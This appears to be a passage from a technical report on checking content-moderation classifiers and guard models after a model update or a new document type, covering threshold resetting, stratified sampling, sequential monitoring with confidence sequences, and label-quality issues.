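Another way to reset the threshold is to choose the value at which the probe flags the same share of live traffic as it did before the update. This needs no stored prompts, and it worked well when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%, the probe still flagged the same share of traffic, so the false positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target on one dataset, and the probe caught only about 21 to 23% of harmful prompts.

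Rescaling the activations that the probe reads can fail for a similar reason. Shire and Kim matched the average and spread of the new activations to those of the probe's training data, half of which was harmful. When they measured the new average and spread on the same training prompts, run through the updated model, the false positive rate was 1.01 to 1.71 times its target. When they measured them on traffic that was 99% harmless, the rate was about 5 to 24 times its target. The rescaling had moved the average of this mostly harmless traffic to the midpoint between harmful and harmless, so many harmless prompts crossed the threshold.

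### From a new model to a new document type

Shire and Kim's experiments changed the language model but kept the same prompts, so the prompts' labels remained correct. This is how the check avoids the limit proved by Garg and colleagues. When only the document type changes, rerunning the stored chat prompts through the same model would give exactly the old scores, however badly the classifier did on the new documents.

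To use the check on court records, an operator would need a reference set of court records that are known to be harmless under the current rules and representative of those the classifier will process. A threshold set on records of property disputes, for example, might wrongly flag a large share of murder trial records. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which re-setting a threshold on harmless inputs restored the false positive rate only when those inputs came from the population on which the threshold had been validated.

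Someone would normally have to read the documents to confirm they are harmless, but this may be unnecessary where harm is extremely rare. If 0.01% of an archive is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 documents contains 0.1 harmful ones on average, which is clean enough for re-setting a threshold. If 1% is harmful, the sample contains about ten, as many as in Shire and Kim's attack, though not all of them would be the highest-scoring kind. The operator can't tell from the scores alone that the share is so low and would need some outside reason to believe it.

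The normal distribution in the formula may also fit the scores of long documents badly. When a document's score is the highest of its passage scores, the distribution tends to have a long upper tail, so the formula would underestimate the share above a high threshold. Counting the reference documents above the threshold avoids this problem but requires a fairly large sample. At a rate of 1%, a set of 1,000 documents has about ten above the threshold, give or take three, and a set of 5,000 has about 50, give or take seven.

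A correct false positive rate would still leave the miss rate unknown, because harmless court records can't show how many harmful ones the classifier misses. Measuring the miss rate requires finding and labelling some harmful records. After the model updates, the probes ranked prompts almost as well as before, so they mostly needed a new threshold. On unfamiliar sources, the ranking often gets worse, as it did in Fomin's held-out-source tests, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

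## Checking performance with small labelled samples

Label-free checks can't measure misses, so someone has to read some of the new documents. Reviewers can easily estimate precision by reading a random sample of the flagged texts and counting the harmful ones. Misses are harder to count because they are rare among the unflagged texts, which nobody normally reviews. Users of a platform report some misses, but an archive has no users to do this. Even for a platform, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that confirmed reports on Pinterest correlated only weakly with how much rule-breaking content people saw.

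A classifier can have high overall accuracy and still miss most harmful texts. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) ran a ten-keyword filter on 1.7 million online comments, 5.9% of them toxic. The filter classified nearly 95% of the comments correctly but found only 33% of the toxic ones. A filter that removed nothing would have been right on 94.1%. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define accuracy. Wei and colleagues argue that it should mean precision and recall (the share of harmful texts that the system catches).

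### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers read 3,000 random unflagged documents and find nothing harmful. If a share *p* of the unflagged documents were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the reviewers can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of the unflagged documents are harmful.

Whether 0.1% is low enough depends on how many harmful documents there are to find. In the earlier example of a million-document archive, the classifier caught 90 harmful documents and left about 990,000 documents unflagged. If 0.1% of those were harmful, it would have missed about 990, so a clean sample of 3,000 only shows that the classifier catches at least 8% of the harmful documents. In the forum example, with 4,500 correct flags among 100,000 comments, the same clean sample would mean that the classifier missed at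 most about 95 harmful comments and caught at least 98%. To show that it had missed no more than ten documents in the archive, reviewers would have to read roughly a quarter of the unflagged documents and find none that were harmful.

Estimating the share takes even more reading than setting an upper limit on it. Wei and colleagues calculate that reviewers must label 865 random texts to get within a fifth of the true share, with 95% confidence, if that share is 10%. They must label 9,508 if it is 1% and 95,941 if it is 0.1%.

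### Sampling by score band

Reviewers can reduce this work by concentrating on the texts most likely to be harmful, provided that they correct for doing so. This is stratified sampling:

1. Score all the unflagged texts with a classifier, which may be the one under test or another.
2. Divide the texts into bands by score.
3. Label a random sample from each band.
4. Weight the result for each band by the band's share of all unflagged texts.

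If band *h* contains *N*ₕ of the *N* unflagged texts, and a share *p*ₕ of its sample is harmful, the estimated share overall is

*p* = Σ (*N*ₕ / *N*) *p*ₕ

The table gives an invented example with a million unflagged documents.

| Score band | Documents | Labelled | Harmful in sample | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 10,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 500 |
| Middle | 90,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 180 |
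| Lowest | 900,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated share of harmful documents is 0.01 × 5% + 0.09 × 0.2% + 0.90 × 0%, which is 0.068%, or 680 documents. Without the weights, the estimate would be 52 in 3,000, about 25 times as high. A simple random sample of 3,000 would contain about two harmful documents, and its standard error would be 0.048 percentage points, compared with 0.014 for the stratified sample.

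The smaller figure is too optimistic because the usual formula counts a band as certainly clean if its sample contains no harmful documents. Even if a sample of 1,000 contains none, 0.3% of the band could still be harmful. In the lowest band, that would be about 2,700 documents, four times the total estimate. This matters most for an unfamiliar document type, because if the classifier fails to recognise a threat in a novel, it will probably put the novel in the lowest band.

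The standard rule for dividing labels among bands makes each band's sample proportional to *N*ₕ√(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)). Even if only one in 10,000 documents in the lowest band is harmful, this rule gives that band about 60% of the labels. Wei and colleagues recommend using bands with equal numbers of texts and, because *p*ₕ is unknown, labelling a small pilot sample in each band first. In their simulation on the online comments, the best design needed up to half as many labels as random sampling. Poor scores make the method less efficient but don't bias the estimate, because people still decide the labels.

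They then looked for personal attacks that moderators had left up on six Reddit forums, using a classifier trained on a seventh. They calculated that stratified sampling would need 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling, so the classifier's scores remained useful on unfamiliar forums. However, the reported error margins look much too narrow. On a legal advice forum, the estimated share of attacks was 1.5%, plus or minus 0.25 points, from 400 labelled comments. That is six attacks, and an ordinary 95% interval for six in 400 runs from about 0.6% to 3.2%. They calculated that even a margin of a fifth of the estimate would need about 5,000 labels.

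Pinterest's system samples items individually rather than in bands. Each item's probability of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by its risk score, and the item is then weighted by the inverse of that probability. In three policy areas, rule-breaking items were 6 to 11 times as common in these samples as in samples drawn by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also simulated scores that had become worse at separating harmful from harmless items. The estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, but the error margin grew by up to 63%. Relying too heavily on the scores also widened the margin. Raising them to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide, because a few low-scoring items then had very large weights.

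*Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) describes another way to combine scores with a small labelled sample. The method estimates the probability of a violation at each score, then applies the resulting curve to all the unlabelled items. As with any calibration, a curve estimated mostly from chat messages may not hold for court records.

### A failing document type in 2% of the traffic

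A classifier's estimated overall performance can be good even if it fails on one document type. Suppose 98% of the traffic is chat messages and 2% is court records, and 5% of each is harmful.

| | Chat messages | Court records | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 98,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful texts | 4,900 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Harmful texts missed | 490 (10%) | 80 (80%) | 570 (11.4%) |
| Harmless texts flagged | 931 (1%) | 380 (20%) | 1,311 (1.4%) |

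The classifier misses four fifths of the harmful court records, but its overall miss rate is only 1.4 percentage points higher than its miss rate on chat messages. A random sample of 1,000 texts would contain about 20 court records, one of them harmful, so a reviewer who sorted the results by document type would still learn almost nothing about how often the classifier misses harmful court records.

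The remedy is to sample each document type separately. A random sample of 300 court records would contain about 15 harmful ones, and the classifier would have missed about 12 of them. With 12 misses out of 15, the 95% interval for the miss rate is 52% to 96%, which is imprecise but far above 10%. The weighted formula still gives the overall figure if each *h* is a document type, or a combination of type and score band.

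Measuring a miss rate more precisely requires many more harmful examples. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested guard models on 100 harmful pairs of prompts and responses in each of 11 categories. Llama Guard 4 caught 50% in one category, with an interval from 40% to 60%. Even where Qwen3Guard caught all 100, the interval went down to 96%. If 5% of court records were harmful, reviewers would have to read about 2,000 random records to find 100 harmful ones. Pinterest can break down a single daily sample by country or content age, but it uses a language model to label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each policy area.

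### Checking again and again

A held-out-source test before release, or a single audit, can't detect a later change. If an operator has reviewers label a few random documents every day and repeats an ordinary significance test on all the labels so far, false alarms build up, as they do with repeated tests on unlabelled data. The observed error rate fluctuates as labels accumulate, and each extra test is another chance for a random high to appear significant. With ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it keeps rising with more tests.

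Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, avoid this with confidence sequences, the error margins that Amoukou and colleagues later adapted to unlabelled data. The version with labels has four steps:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled texts of the old type, and calculate an upper bound on the true rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, the largest increase in errors that is acceptable.
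3. After each new label or batch of labels, calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the old upper bound plus the tolerance.

Suppose the old error rate was 5%, with an upper bound of 7.5%, and the tolerance is five percentage points. The alarm sounds when the lower bound on the new error rate passes 12.5%. If the classifier is wrong on 20% of the new documents, the lower bound might be 8% after 100 documents, which is too low for an alarm, and 14% after 500, which is high enough.

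If each of the two bounds has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. An operator could get a similar guarantee by allotting a smaller share of the 5% to each successive check, but the margins would be wider and the alarm would come later. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulation of continuous monitoring, the ordinary margin's error rate soon exceeded the 10% target, while the error rate of their margin stayed within it.

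Because the method averages over everything since monitoring began, a long period with few errors can delay an alarm. After 2,000 labels with an error rate of 5%, another 2,000 with an error rate of 20% would raise the average to only 12.5%. An operator should therefore start a separate monitor when a new document type arrives. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a method for detecting changes partway through a stream. Its expected delay is shorter when the error rate rises more.

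Misses are still hard to measure when harmful documents are rare. The method accepts any measure of loss with a fixed maximum, so an operator can count a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. But if 0.01% of documents are harmful, a random sample of 2,000 will probably contain no harmful ones, and the monitor will have measured only false alarms.

The experiments used simulated data and images, not moderation text. For example, a program trained to read handwritten digits did consistently worse when the digits were shifted, but not when they were blurred or had zigzags drawn over them. Of these three changes, only the shift caused the monitor to raise an alarm.

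### Correcting a model's labels with human ones

A language model can label far more documents than people can, but its labels may be wrong, especially on an unfamiliar document type. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many such labels with a few human ones. Their estimate of the classifier's error rate is

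*R* = *e*_human + η(*u*_model − *e*_model)

Here *e*_human is the classifier's error rate on the human-labelled texts, measured against the human labels. On the same texts, *e*_model is its error rate measured against the model's labels, while *u*_model is its error rate against the model's labels on the texts without human labels. The weight η sets how much the estimate relies on the model's labels, and at zero the estimate uses only human labels.

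Suppose people label 100 court records and find that the classifier was wrong on 15. According to the model's labels, the classifier was wrong on 10 of those 100 records and on 120 of another 1,000. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 15% + (12% − 10%) = 17%. The estimate is higher than 15% because the 100 records appear, from the model's labels, to be slightly easier than usual.

The model doesn't have to be accurate. Both samples come from the same stream, so on average its mistakes affect *u*_model and *e*_model equally and cancel out. An inaccurate model only makes the estimate less precise. In the example, suppose eight of the ten verdicts the model marks as wrong are among the 15 that people mark as wrong. The standard error is then about 3.1 points, compared with 3.6 for the human labels alone. Labelling about 30% more records by hand would give the same improvement.

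Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor, and the monitor's guarantee on false alarms still holds. They also adjust η during monitoring, using only earlier data. In their tests, each time step included one human-labelled item and 15 unlabelled ones.

The first test gradually added noise to a classifier's input images. The classifier's error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only human labels did so at about step 800. A monitor that used no human labels raised no alarm.

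The second test used a small language model that answered exam, medical and common-sense questions, which became harder from step 200. The error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and human labels alone did so at about step 530. The alarm came at about step 450 when GPT-4.1 was the labelling model, and at about step 509 with the weakest model tested.

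The gains are therefore real but modest. The researchers also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than the usual 5%, and a stricter limit would delay all the alarms. None of the paper's tasks, which include a telecommunications test, involves moderation. On unfamiliar documents, the labelling model may well miss the same threats as the classifier. The human labels would correct for this on average, but only if the sample contained enough of those threats.

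### What guard model documentation discloses

An operator could use published results to decide which document types to check first, but the main results for three widely used guard models aren't broken down by document type. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives separate scores for prompts and responses, for different languages and for each benchmark. Qwen3Guard has a strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. The report's averages overstate the model's performance because they use whichever mode did better on each benchmark, and an operator with mixed traffic and no labels can't know which mode to choose for each text.

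The Llama Guard 4 model card hosted by NVIDIA reports results on an in-house test set of model outputs. The model caught 69% of unsafe outputs in English, with a false positive rate of 11%, and 43% in other languages, with a false positive rate of 3%. The card also reports results for prompts with one image and with several. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* recommends using the model to classify content under a policy that the operator supplies. But the report's safety results, including an initial test in several languages, measure how the model behaves as a chatbot, a use OpenAI does not intend.

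An operator could not use any of these divisions to learn how the models perform on court records or novels. The *ExpGuard* paper comes somewhat closer, because it reports results for specialised professional fields separately from those on eight public benchmarks. But these fields are subjects rather than document types, and a short question about medicine and a patient's file are different types of document on the same subject.

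### When the reviewers disagree

All of these methods rely on the reviewers' labels being correct, which is a riskier assumption on unfamiliar genres. Aoyama and colleagues' second annotator, for example, matched the official parse much less often on dictionary entries than on the unusual genres as a whole. Harm labels may vary in the same way, since reviewers used to chat messages have to decide how to label a slur in a novel or a threat quoted in a court judgment.

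Label errors can make a classifier look worse on a new document type than it is. Suppose it is wrong on 5% of both chat messages and novel passages, while reviewers mislabel 3% of the messages and 12% of the passages. If the errors are independent, the classifier will disagree with the reviewers on about 8% of the messages and 16% of the passages. It appears twice as bad on novels, although only the reviewers are less accurate on them. If the reviewers instead make the same mistakes as the classifier, for example by overlooking the same coded threats, the measured error rate will be too low.

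Low base rates cause problems for labellers as well as classifiers. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the others, about half of the apparent violations are false. They can correct for this with the same formula that works backwards from a flag rate, but they need accurate estimates of the labeller's error rates. They get these by having people relabel a random part of the daily sample, because the labeller may do worse on risky items than on a convenient test set.

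More labels don't help if the reviewers are unsure of the rules. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, daily changes in their estimates come less from sampling error than from unclear cases and changes in topic. The majority verdict of three human reviewers also differed measurably from the verdict of a single reviewer.

An operator can measure how consistent the labels are by having two people independently label the same 200 or so texts of each document type. If they agree on 95% of chat messages but 80% of novel passages, the operator probably needs to add written rules for fiction and quotation before using the labels to judge the classifier. Where harm is rare, a second reading of every document labelled harmful takes little time and catches many harmless documents labelled harmful by mistake. It doesn't catch harmful documents that the first reader labelled harmless,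 so a random sample of the documents labelled harmless needs a second reading too.
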